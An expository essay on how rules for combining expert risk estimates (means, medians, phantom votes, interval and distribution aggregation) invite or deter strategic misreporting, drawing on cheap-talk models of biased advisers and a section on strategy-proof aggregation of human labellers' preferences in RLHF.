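Estimates of rare risks sometimes differ by factors of a thousand, and the largest then dominates an ordinary average. Some analysts therefore prefer the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n reports. For the four estimates of engine risk that Feynman listed, the geometric mean is about 1 in 2,100, while the ordinary average is about 1 in 220.

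The geometric mean reverses the incentive, because extremely low reports move it more than extremely high ones. The honest reports of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent have a geometric mean of about 4.7. If the expert at 1 reports 0.0001 instead, the panel figure falls to about 0.74. If the expert at 15 reports 100 instead, it rises only to 6.8. A single report of zero makes the panel figure zero, which lets one expert override the rest in favour of going ahead. Reporting zero means claiming that the harm is impossible, but an expert unwilling to claim that can achieve nearly the same effect by reporting a small enough positive number.

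When all five experts act strategically and may report any number above zero, the geometric mean ends up at the least worried expert's true estimate, which here is 1 per cent. The other four report 100 per cent, and the least worried expert brings the mean down to exactly 1 per cent by reporting one hundred-millionth of a per cent.

A decision maker could set a lowest permitted report. With a floor of 0.0001 per cent, the equilibrium figure in this panel is 3, but the choice of floor then influences the result as much as any expert does. Under this rule, rounding small reports up to the nearest permitted value also affects the result.

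### Why nobody gains by misreporting to a median

The case for the median assumes single-peaked preferences, as did the earlier argument about the highest-report rule. Duncan Black showed in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948) that with such preferences, the median target can defeat any other figure in a majority vote. Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) addressed the incentive to misreport.

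Let t be an expert's target, and m the median when that expert reports t. There are three cases:

1. If t is above m, any other report above m leaves the median where it is. A report at or below m either leaves it there or lowers it, which takes it further from t.
2. If t is below m, the same argument applies in reverse. Lower reports change nothing, and a report above m can only raise the median.
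3. If t equals m, the expert already has the figure he or she wants.

Reporting t is therefore at least as good as any other report, whatever the colleagues report. In the panel of five, the expert whose estimate is 15 would like a median higher than 5 but can only lower it, for example to 3 by reporting 2.

Rollmann points out that the median has many equilibria besides the truthful one, and that some are bad for everybody. For example, if all five experts reported 50, the median would be 50 and no expert could change it alone. The mean has no such equilibria in a vote on a single number. Still, an expert loses nothing by reporting the true target under a median, so a panel would probably need a strong convention to end up at 50.

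### Phantom votes

The median belongs to a larger family of rules. Moulin proved that, with single-peaked preferences, a rule that uses only the reported targets and treats all experts alike is strategy-proof only if it can be written as a median of the reports and some fixed numbers, called *phantom votes*. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates his theorem with n + 1 phantoms for n experts. If the rule must never pick a figure that every expert would like to move in the same direction, one phantom must be at 0 and one at 100. These two cancel out, which leaves four phantoms for a panel of five.

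The mean doesn't belong to this family if experts report honestly. But the figure it produces once they have all exaggerated is the median of their five targets and phantom votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In the example, those nine numbers are

1, 3, 5, 10, **15**, 20, 40, 60, 80

and the middle one is 15, as in the table of revisions.

This works for any five targets. Suppose the mean has settled at one expert's target, with k experts wanting more and 4 − k wanting less. The first group reports 100 and the second reports 0, so the mean lies between 20k and 20(k + 1). Exactly 4 − k of the phantom votes lie above that interval. Together with the k higher targets, they put four numbers above the mean and leave four below it. If the mean instead settles between targets, every expert reports an end of the scale, and the mean equals one of the phantom votes.

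Trimmed means fall between the mean and the median. Li, Wu and colleagues leave them to future work, but the effect of trimming on the panel of five is easy to work out. With honest reports, the trimmed mean is 6. The expert at 15 can't raise it further, because trimming already drops that report. The expert at 10 can raise it by reporting 15 or more, so here trimming removes the incentive to exaggerate for the most alarmed expert but not for a more moderate one.

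In one equilibrium, the experts at 1, 3 and 5 report 0, the expert at 10 reports 30, and the expert at 15 reports 30 or more. Trimming leaves reports of 0, 0 and 30, so the trimmed mean is 10.

| Rule | Phantom votes that give the same figure | Figure if all report honestly | Figure in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest report | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 6% | 10% |
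| Mean | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 6.8% | 15% |
| Highest report | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 15% | 15% |

In this panel, averaging produces the same figure as the worst-case rule, even though it looks more moderate. With five experts, this happens whenever every target is below 20 per cent, so it could be the usual result for rare risks. With twenty experts, the lowest phantom vote is at 5 per cent, so averaging resembles the worst-case rule only if every target is below 5 per cent.

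A decision maker who likes the result of strategic averaging could get it without the exaggeration by announcing the phantom votes and taking the median of those votes and the experts' reports. The experts would then have no reason to hide their targets. Freeman and colleagues show that only evenly spaced phantoms also respect proportions, so that if two of five experts report 100 and the others report 0, the result is 40. They credit Caragiannis and colleagues with showing that this placement also stays closer to the honest mean, in the worst case, than any other.

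Phantom votes can also make the rule more cautious without giving any one expert a veto. Suppose a regulator places two phantoms at 8 per cent and two at 100. The panel figure in the example is then 8. It falls below 8 only if all five experts report less than 8, and it rises above 8 only if at least three report more. One worried expert can therefore keep the figure from falling below 8, but can't raise it above the 20 per cent at which the project stops. The regulator has to choose the 8 openly, as a matter of policy, before the reports come in.

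### What the median cannot do

Under a median rule, experts report the figure they want the panel to reach, which may not be the figure they believe. Suppose all five experts think that regulators react too weakly, and each wants a panel figure 80 per cent above his or her honest estimate. They report 1.8, 5.4, 9, 18 and 27 per cent, and the median is 9. None of them could have gained by reporting anything else, so the theorem holds. But a decision maker who reads 9 per cent as the panel's belief is mistaken, because the median of the experts' honest estimates is 5.

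The decision maker could correct for this by using a lower rank. Dietrich and List point to research in which a suitably chosen quantile rule does better than the median when individual estimates tend to be too high or too low. Here the second-lowest report is 5.4, close to the median belief. Since every quantile rule is strategy-proof, the experts have no reason to raise their reports in response. Dividing every report by 1.8 would give them a reason, because they could cancel the correction by multiplying their reports by 1.8 again. But choosing the right rank requires knowing how far the targets exceed the beliefs. If the panel had been honest, the second-lowest report would have been 3, which is too low.

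Any three of the five experts can set the median if they want the same figure. Whoever appoints the panel can also set it, without anyone misreporting. Replacing the experts at 1 and 3 with two who sincerely believe 15 raises the median from 5 to 15, while the mean rises only to 12. Because experts have so little to gain from exaggerating under a median, people who want to influence the result have more reason to try to influence who is on the panel.

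The median also discards information from outlying experts. If the most worried expert believes 90 per cent instead of 15, the mean of honest reports rises from 6.8 to 21.8 per cent, while the median stays at 5. A decision maker who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should put the chance of harm at 21.8 per cent and stop the project, but under the median rule it would go ahead. Li, Wu and colleagues mention a similar reason for the mean's popularity: some policymakers think extreme outliers should count, even if that allows some cheating.

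With enough independent experts, this loss might not matter. Dietrich and List prove that the chance of the median being exactly right approaches certainty as the group grows. They assume that members' errors are independent and follow the same pattern, and that each member has a less than 50% chance of overestimating and a less than 50% chance of underestimating. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Experts on a new danger have often read the same few papers, and adding more experts doesn't remove the errors they share.

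### Quantities that depend on each other

Panels often have to estimate several linked quantities, and taking the median of each can produce inconsistent results. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
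|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent with one another, but the median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Averaging fails as well, since multiplying the corresponding means gives a GDP of 3,090 billion.

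Taking medians of the first two quantities and calculating the third restores consistency, but it also restores the incentive to misreport. Suppose three engineers estimate the chance of an accident at a plant and the chance that its containment would then fail. The first believes these chances are 10 and 50 per cent, the second 2 and 90, and the third 20 and 10. Their estimates of the chance of a release, the product of the two, are 5, 1.8 and 2 per cent. The median estimates are 10 per cent for an accident and 50 per cent for containment failure, so the calculated chance of a release is 5 per cent.

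The second engineer thinks this is much too high. By reporting an 18 per cent chance of containment failure instead of 90, the engineer moves the median for containment to 18 per cent and the calculated risk of a release to exactly the 1.8 per cent he or she thinks is right. Getting that result requires telling the panel that the containment is far safer than the engineer believes.

Dietrich and List prove that no clever rule escapes the problem entirely. Their theorem applies whenever three or more quantities constrain one another in a way that doesn't reduce to separate links between pairs, as with a product. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

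- It accepts any set of individually consistent estimates.
- Its own results are always consistent.
- It treats all experts equally.
- When the panel is split between two sets of estimates, it favours neither set in advance.
- Nobody can ever move a collective estimate towards their own by misreporting.

Dietrich and List first prove that if nobody can manipulate the rule, the collective figure for each quantity must depend only on the reports about that quantity and must not change when another expert comes to agree with it. They then show that these two properties conflict with the other four conditions. They find those four hard to give up, so a panel that estimates linked risks may have to accept some opportunity to manipulate.

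A decision maker can avoid the conflict by asking only for the quantity that determines the decision. In the plant example, the median of the three estimates of a release is 2 per cent, and nobody can gain by misreporting. But the decision maker then learns nothing about whether to spend money on preventing accidents or strengthening the containment.

### Whole distributions and ranges

An expert who forecasts the size of a volcanic eruption may give a probability for each possible size. These probabilities are also linked quantities, because they have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose one volcanologist is certain that the eruption will be small, another that it will be moderate and a third that it will be large. The median probability is then zero for every size.

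In *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) avoid this for outcomes with a natural order by working with thresholds. For each size, they take every expert's probability that the eruption will be no larger, and combine those probabilities with a strategy-proof rule. They call a method *level-strategyproof* if no expert can, by misreporting, move the panel's probability for any threshold closer to the one he or she actually believes. This suits a regulator who will evacuate a town if the chance of a large eruption exceeds some level, even if nobody knows that level in advance.

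Two of the methods give different results for the three volcanologists. The first takes the ordinary median at each threshold. Only one of the three expects nothing larger than a small eruption, so the median there is 0, but two expect nothing larger than a moderate one, so the median there is 100 per cent. The combined forecast therefore gives a moderate eruption a probability of 100 per cent. The second method adds evenly spaced phantom votes at each threshold and gives each size a probability of one third. The second result is more useful for a regulator worried about the worst case, because the first gives a large eruption zero probability.

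Freeman and colleagues developed a different method for dividing budgets, where the items have no natural order. They take a median with phantom votes for each item and slide the phantoms upwards together until the results add up to the whole budget. Nobody can gain by misreporting if they judge a result by its total difference from their own proposal, summed across items. Laraki and Varloot object that this measure suits eruptions badly, because to an expert who is certain of a small eruption, a panel certain of a moderate one would seem just as wrong as a panel certain of the largest.

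Experts may also give a range instead of a single probability. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies rules that rank the reported lower limits and pick the one at a fixed position, then do the same for the upper limits, possibly at a different position. If three experts give ranges of 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, taking the median of each limit gives 2 to 5. Such rules are strategy-proof if each expert likes a range less as either limit moves away from the one they want. Averaging the limits brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

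Fewer strategy-proof rules are available when experts report ranges than when they report single figures. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, shows that for an odd number of experts, taking the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits is the only strategy-proof rule that treats experts equally and never picks a range that everyone could agree to improve. For an even number, no such rule exists. Single figures allow such rules even with an even number of experts, because a phantom vote can break the tie.

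Experts who report ranges can also make deals with each other. Suppose three experts want ranges of 2 to 20, 6 to 10 and 4 to 15. Taking the median of each limit gives 4 to 15. The first expert cares mostly about the lower limit, and the second mostly about the upper. If both report 2 to 10, the panel's range becomes 2 to 10, and each gets the limit they care about most. Neither could have achieved this alone. With a single figure and a plain median, no group can make one of its members better off without making another worse off. Yu finds that for ranges, the only rules that prevent such deals either fix one of the limits in advance or respond to just one expert.

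### Experts who learn from each other

Black and Moulin assume that each expert's target is fixed. But experts who respect their colleagues may want the panel figure to reflect everyone's evidence, so their targets depend on what the others know. Frank Rosar's *Continuous decisions by a committee* (2015) compares the average and the median in this setting. If private information is uniformly distributed and the organizer chooses the range of permitted reports well, the average serves the members better overall than the median. With many members, this holds for other distributions too.

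The permitted range limits how far experts can exaggerate. In the panel of five, even with fixed targets, if the highest permitted report is 30 instead of 100, the expert at 15 reports 30, the expert at 10 reports 20, the others report 0, and the mean is 10. With a limit of 20, the two more worried experts both report 20 and the mean is 8, close to the honest 6.8. The average then still responds to how many experts are worried, but no single report can distort it much.

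If reports are limited to 20, an expert who sincerely believes 40 cannot say so. The organizer must also choose the range before seeing the reports, and may have little idea which range is reasonable for a new kind of danger. Rosar's result supports keeping the mean when the experts want much the same thing and the plausible range is known. It gives less support for averaging reports between 0 and 100 per cent about a danger nobody has measured.

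### Labellers who train AI systems

AI developers face the same choice of rule when they train systems on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human labellers compare pairs of a system's answers. Developers use the comparisons to estimate how much people value different answers, then train the system to produce answers that score well. A labeller who wants the system to behave in a particular way can misreport which answers they prefer.

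*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of strategic misreporting with two labellers and two possible answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each labeller, and the second is worth 0.75 to the first labeller and nothing to the other. A system that maximizes total value gives the first answer if both labellers are honest. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike the quality that the other values, the estimated total favours the second answer, and the first labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. This is much like reporting 0 or 100 to shift an average.

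They prove that one strategic labeller can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad. A maximin method, designed to serve the least satisfied labeller as well as possible, isn't strategy-proof either. But with k labellers and no further assumptions, any fully strategy-proof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best policy's total value.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection, with a method called the pessimistic median. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, so the method picks the policy that does best under its least favourable median. This pessimism is about errors in estimating preferences and doesn't give the most alarmed labeller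 extra influence.

Labellers can still gain a little by misreporting, because estimation errors can change which labeller is in the middle. The upper limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling that number halves the limit. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided there are enough comparisons for each labeller.

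These guarantees hold only if the system can vary each feature of its answers independently. If more thorough answers are always longer, for example, then thoroughness and length are linked, like the accident and the release at the plant, and the guarantees no longer apply.

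## Theory: what a decision maker can learn from several biased advisers

The decision makers so far apply a rule to the reports and accept the resulting figure. Ministers and chief executives more often listen to advice, consider why the adviser is giving it, and then decide. Economists call advice *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to give, nobody can verify it and it binds nobody. The *adviser's bias* is the gap between the action the adviser wants and the action the decision maker would want with the same knowledge. In the earlier example of the chemical store, an honest estimate of 10 per cent implied a distance of 100 metres and the expert wanted 180, so the expert's bias was 80 metres.

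### One adviser and three messages

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much a single biased adviser can convey. In the simplest version of their model, the true state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows θ and the decision maker doesn't. After hearing the adviser, the decision maker chooses an action y. The two have these losses:

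decision maker: (y − θ)²

adviser: (y − θ − b)²

The decision maker wants y to match the state, and the adviser wants y to exceed the state by the bias b. Suppose b is 0.05 and both of them know this. If the decision maker believed every report, the adviser would add 0.05 to the truth. The decision maker would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add 0.10, and so on. The adviser therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, but can still credibly send a vaguer message.

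In equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, and the decision maker chooses the midpoint of that interval. At each cut-off between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so the adviser's preferred action there, the cut-off plus b, must lie halfway between them. For consecutive cut-offs aᵢ₋₁, aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁, this means

aᵢ + b = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 4

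which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. With three intervals of widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, the total is 3w + 0.6 = 1, so w is 2/15 and the cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth interval would not fit, since the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Message | True state | Width | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
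| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

When advisers tend to exaggerate danger, their warnings are least precise about the gravest dangers. An adviser who knows that the state is 0.95 cannot convey this, because one who knows that it is 0.6 would use the same words. The decision maker learns only that the state is high and chooses 0.73.

Two intervals of widths w and w + 4b fit only if 4b is less than 1. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing, and the decision maker always chooses 0.5. Even with a small bias, there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the decision maker ignores the advice. For a bias of 0.05, the three-interval equilibrium is the most informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original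 proof that such interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

This hurts the adviser too. If honest reports were credible, the action would always miss the adviser's target by 0.05. With three messages, the root-mean-square miss is about 0.14. The decision maker's root-mean-square error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 without advice. Both would gain if the adviser could make a binding promise to tell the truth, but cheap talk does not allow one.

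### Discounting and inflated language

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser's choice of words doesn't affect the decision as long as the decision maker knows what each word stands for. An adviser could say "catastrophic" for the middle interval and "apocalyptic" for the top one, and the decision maker would choose the same actions as if the words had been milder. This makes exaggeration hard to define, because everybody understands the inflated word correctly. Exaggeration deceives only if part of the audience takes it literally.

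Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add such listeners to the model. Suppose a share q of the audience takes the report at face value, and the rest know how much the adviser inflates and subtract it. With the same quadratic losses and a scale that has no upper end, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reports

θ + b/q

With a bias of 0.05 and an audience that is half credulous, the adviser adds 0.10 to the truth. The credulous half chooses an action 0.10 too high, while the sceptical half subtracts 0.10 and chooses the correct action. The average action is therefore 0.05 too high, which is what the adviser wanted. If only a tenth of the audience is credulous, the adviser adds 0.50. Public scepticism thus makes the adviser's claims more extreme, because the adviser has to move fewer believers further.

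Moral or legal deterrents to lying have a similar effect. If the adviser also loses c times the squared distance between the report and the truth, and all the listeners are sceptical, the report is inflated by b/c. An adviser with a weaker conscience exaggerates more, but sceptical listeners still learn the truth.

Even an unbiased adviser has reason to exaggerate when some listeners discount what advisers report. Suppose listeners mistake an unbiased adviser for a typical one, whose bias is 0.05. If half of them are credulous, the sceptics subtract 0.10 from the report, so an honest report of 0.40 leads them to an estimate of 0.30. A report of 0.50 would lead the sceptics to the correct estimate but mislead the credulous listeners. An unbiased adviser who gives equal weight to both groups does best to report 0.45. This is strategic exaggeration, even though the adviser does not want to push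 the decision beyond what the evidence supports.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how far advisers can inflate their estimates. If they usually add 0.10, everyone whose honest estimate is 0.90 or more may report 1. A cluster of very high estimates could therefore come from advisers with quite different beliefs, and even a sceptical decision maker couldn't tell them apart. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) describes a 2010 model by Ying Chen in which the adviser may be truthful. The model produces exaggeration, scepticism and a cluster of messages at the top of the scale.

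### The climate expert nobody believes

Listeners may ignore an expert because they expect exaggeration, whether or not the expert exaggerates. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) analyses this with a model of climate damage. An expert knows how harmful emissions are and announces it to n countries, each of which then chooses how much to emit. Each country bears only its own share of the harm, but the expert cares about the total harm to all of them.

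Suppose there are two identical countries, and the harm to each from a given amount of emissions is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 3. Without advice, each country acts on the average, 2. The expert wants each country to count the harm to the other as well, and so to act as if its own harm were twice the true figure. If the true figure is 1, the lowest possible, the expert wants the countries to act as if it were 2, which they already do. For any higher figure, the expert wants them more worried than they are. The countries can work out that the expert would never gain by reassuring them, so they ignore the warnings.

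Under mild technical assumptions, Colo and Pommey prove that communication fails completely whenever

expected harm to one country ≤ n × lowest possible harm to one country

With harm between 1 and 50, the average is 25.5, so 26 countries meet the condition. Greater uncertainty helps the expert because it raises the chance that the countries are too worried and the expert would want to tell them so. The result also requires everyone to accept that some harm is certain. If the lowest possible harm in the two-country example were 0.1 instead of 1, the average would be 1.55 and the condition would require 16 countries.

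Colo and Pommey believe that real climate scientists tell the truth about what they know, and that experts who are ignored "speak into the wind". In their model, an expert who puts any weight on the countries' welfare won't fully disclose in equilibrium, even if the expert also cares about accuracy. When some countries are more exposed than others, an expert who sides with the more exposed half can be credible in cases where one who counts all countries equally is not.

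The model assumes that experts all give the same message, that nobody can check their claims and that they have no reputation to protect. Colo and Pommey call this an extreme case, which arguably held in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the evidence came from computer models and ancient ice that the public could not assess. The model explains disbelief today less well, because many of the predicted effects are now visible. Colo and Pommey also cite experiments by Arthur Lupia in which perceived expertise and a perceived difference of interests were enough to predict whether people found a source credible. These results support the idea that listeners discount experts whose interests differ from their own, but they do not show that listeners reason about total and individual harm as the countries in the model do.

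### A second adviser

In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), a decision maker consults two biased advisers in turn. The second adviser hears the first, and the decision maker hears both. Both advisers know the state exactly, and everyone knows both biases. Even so, consulting a second adviser is not a complete remedy, because no equilibrium reveals the state in every case.

A second adviser adds nothing if both advisers are biased in the same direction, have the same knowledge, and know about each other. For example, a decision maker with advisers whose biases are 0.05 and 0.10 does no better than by listening to the first alone. Krishna and Morgan find that even the more biased adviser would prefer, in advance, that only the first be consulted. A second adviser with new evidence could contribute something, and two opinions would be better than one if neither adviser knew that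 the decision maker was consulting someone else.

Advisers with opposed biases are more useful, because one has a reason to object when the other overstates. Suppose one wants the action 0.25 too high and the other wants it 0.25 too low. Consulted alone, neither could convey anything. The following procedure is an equilibrium for the two together:

1. The adviser who leans upwards speaks first, and either names a figure of at least 0.5 or says only that the state is below 0.5.
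2. If the first adviser named a figure, the second either accepts it or proposes one that is lower by at least 0.5.
3. The decision maker follows an accepted figure, follows the second adviser's figure if there is an objection, and chooses 0.25 if the first adviser said "below 0.5".

Suppose the state is 0.8 and the first adviser reports it truthfully. The second adviser wants a decision of 0.55. Accepting the report leads to 0.8 and objecting leads to 0.3 at best. Both are 0.25 away from 0.55, so the second adviser gains nothing by objecting. If the first adviser claims 0.9 instead, the second can propose 0.4, which is much closer to 0.55 than 0.9 is. The first adviser then gets 0.4 instead of the 0.8 that a truthful report would have produced.

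The decision maker learns every state above 0.5 exactly. Below 0.5, the scale has no room for an objection that large, so the decision maker learns only that the state is in the bottom half. The typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.10. If the two advisers spoke in the opposite order, a mirror-image procedure would reveal the exact state only in the bottom half. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may lead to full disclosure.

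This works only if the biases are moderate. If the second adviser's bias is 0.5 or more, an objection would have to be lower by the whole length of the scale, so the procedure reveals nothing. Krishna and Morgan find more generally that consulting two extremists together is no more useful than consulting one alone, and that consulting two advisers also gains nothing if an extremist speaks last. So it may be worth hearing from two opposed camps, for example on AI risk, but only if at least one of them wants something reasonably close to what the decision maker wants.

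The decision maker also needs to know the second adviser's bias quite precisely. For example, the bias might be 0.30 when the decision maker thinks it is 0.25. If the state is 0.8, the second adviser's target is 0.5. An objection that lowers the action to 0.3 misses this target by 0.2, while accepting the truth misses it by 0.3. The second adviser therefore objects to an honest report, and the decision maker believes the objection.

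### Reports at the same time, and small mistakes

Advisers who report privately and at the same time can't respond to each other, but the decision maker can compare their reports. In 1989 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled a legislature that hears two committee members with opposed interests. Battaglini credits them with the first such analysis of several biased advisers and one question in a 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. They found an equilibrium in which some information is lost, but did not prove that the legislature could do no better.

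Battaglini shows that a decision maker can sometimes learn the full truth from two biased advisers who know the same thing. If both lean upwards, the decision maker can apply the lowest-report rule from earlier and believe the lower report. An adviser who expects the other to be truthful can't raise the lower report by overstating, and doesn't want to reduce it. If the advisers lean in opposite directions, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists as long as their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, biases of 0.25 in each direction just meet this condition.

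Battaglini doesn't think such equilibria are plausible, however. When the advisers have opposed biases, these equilibria depend on what the decision maker concludes if the two reports disagree. Since the reports never disagree in equilibrium, the decision maker can draw almost any conclusion from a disagreement. He can therefore treat it as proof of a lie and respond in a way that deters both advisers.

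Once advisers can make mistakes, even honest ones will sometimes disagree. Battaglini supposes that each has a tiny chance of observing a random state instead of the true one, without knowing it. The decision maker then has to weigh the two reports, and the resulting estimate moves gradually as either report changes. At least one adviser can then gain by shading a report a little. When there is only one question to answer, truthful reporting by both advisers therefore breaks down with even a tiny chance of error, whatever their biases. If the biases are large enough, no other way of conveying the full truth works either.

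A decision maker who believes the lower of two alarmed advisers can also be misled if the advisers agree beforehand to both overstate by 0.05. Neither adviser loses anything by keeping to the agreement, and the decision maker sees two matching reports and has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Two questions for two advisers

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) is better known for showing that two advisers can reveal everything they know when a decision has more than one part, even if their goals differ greatly from the decision maker's. The decision maker asks each adviser only about the matter that the other would distort.

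Suppose a regulator has to set separate precautions against a leak and a fire at a plant, and the true risks are 5 and 2 per cent. Adviser A would like the regulator's figure for a leak to be 2 points too high and the figure for a fire 1 point too high. Adviser B would like the leak figure 1 point too high and the fire figure 1 point too low. The regulator asks them different questions:

- A reports the leak risk minus the fire risk, which is 5 − 2 = 3.
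- B reports twice the leak risk plus the fire risk, which is 10 + 2 = 12.

The regulator can solve the two equations for the two unknowns and get exactly 5 and 2. The quantity A reports follows the direction of B's bias (leak up, fire down), and the quantity B reports follows the direction of A's bias.

A could exaggerate by reporting 4 instead of 3. If B still reports 12, the regulator calculates about 5.33 for a leak and 1.33 for a fire. A wanted 7 and 3. The exaggeration moves the leak estimate a third of a point towards A's target but the fire estimate two thirds of a point away from it, so the result is slightly further from the target than the truth was. When B reports honestly, A can move the pair of estimates only along one line, and the truth is already the point on that line closest to A's target. The same holds for B when A reports honestly.

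The size of the biases doesn't matter here, but the two biases must not lie along the same line. If A wanted the figures raised by 200 and 100 points instead of 2 and 1, the same questions would work, as long as the scale had no ends. Everyone must know the direction of each bias, but an adviser doesn't need to know how far the other would like to push the decision. In Battaglini's version with quadratic losses, the advisers also can't do better by secretly coordinating their answers.

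Battaglini's opening example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, as described by David Austen-Smith. Environmentalists gave the House a great deal of information about health and almost ignored the economic costs, while their opponents talked almost entirely about costs, especially lost jobs. The example shows that advisers can specialize, but these specialized in the wrong subjects for the simplest version of the model. In that version, the House should learn about jobs from the lobby that would overstate the health effects, and about health from the lobby that would overstate the job losses. In practice, each lobby probably knows most about the subject it would most like to distort.

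The method also wastes information when advisers know the truth only approximately. Suppose A and B each have noisy estimates of both risks. The regulator would like to average the two estimates of each risk, which would halve the variance if the errors were independent and equally large. But if A's answers affect both figures, A can push the result in the direction of A's bias, and the incentive to exaggerate returns. This problem is more serious for a panel assessing a new kind of danger than it was for the House in 1977, because nobody on the panel knows the state exactly. Battaglini later studied noisy advisers in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004).

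### When the scale has ends

Battaglini's result also assumes that the state can be anywhere in the plane. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show what changes when the possible states are limited. In their example, a policymaker divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants more spent on the military. Under Battaglini's approach, the policymaker would ask the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military, then give the rest to healthcare.

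If the analysts' answers are 80 per cent for education and 30 per cent for the military, the total exceeds the budget. At least one analyst must have lied, but the policymaker can't tell which and still has to make a choice. Unless that choice is bad for both analysts, one of them may lie to bring it about.

In this example, the policymaker can respond by spending everything on healthcare, which neither analyst prefers to the result of telling the truth, however strong their biases. But if the left-wing analyst wanted to take money only from the military, and the right-wing analyst only from education, any outcome that hurt one would please the other. With large enough biases, they could not reveal everything.

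Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full disclosure remains possible if the biases are small compared with the range of possible states. Two biases are small enough if they add up to no more than half the greatest distance between any two states. When the biases are very large, full disclosure is possible only if some state can serve as a punishment for both advisers. If the set of possible states has a smooth edge, as a disc does, this requires the biases to point in exactly the same direction.

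If small disagreements between the advisers are not allowed to cause large jumps in the decision maker's beliefs, full disclosure is impossible for two-part questions whose possible answers form a set with a smooth edge. This is true however small the biases are, unless they point the same way. But as long as the biases aren't exactly opposed, and under some mild conditions, the best equilibrium still gives the decision maker at least a fixed amount of information, no matter how large the biases become. By contrast, a single adviser with a large enough bias on a single question conveys nothing. Consulting several advisers is therefore still useful under realistic conditions, even when full disclosure is impossible.

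### Giving up the right to discount

Some decision makers can't interpret advice because they must follow official rules on how to use it. Rausser and colleagues study a centre that simply averages the reports it receives, as the administrators of the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR did with banks' estimates after discarding the highest and lowest. In their model, each expert knows one part of the truth, such as a project's cost or its revenue, and everyone knows the experts' biases.

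Experts in this model exaggerate partly because others do, like the earlier panelists who revised their reports in turn. Suppose one expert wants the average report to be 45 and the other wants it to be 55. On a scale from 0 to 100, they end up reporting 0 and 100, and the average is 50. On a scale from −50 to 150, they end up reporting −50 and 150, and the average is still 50. If the scale had no limits, each would keep exaggerating more in response to the other, without end.

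Rausser and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists only if reports are limited, and that at most one expert can be sure of never hitting the limits. Experts whose reports hit a limit send the same number for different evidence, so the centre loses information. In the cases Rausser and colleagues solve fully, narrowing the scale doesn't help, although the earlier example of a panel limited to reports of 20 or 30 per cent suggested that it could restrain exaggeration. A scale narrower than the range of the evidence makes the experts worse off. Once the scale is at least as wide as that range, its width has no effect.

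A decision maker who commits to acting on the highest report can't discount it, but an expert still does best to report exactly their target. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 therefore reports θ + 0.05, which gives the decision maker a precise figure that is slightly too high. This works only if the commitment is real. If the decision maker secretly subtracted 0.05, they would be back to three vague messages once the adviser found out.

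The table compares the typical errors in that setting. Without any advice, the typical error is 0.29. The third column uses the procedure with two advisers who are equally biased in opposite directions. In the last column, reports can't exceed 1, and the results are the same whether or not the downward-leaning adviser also reports.

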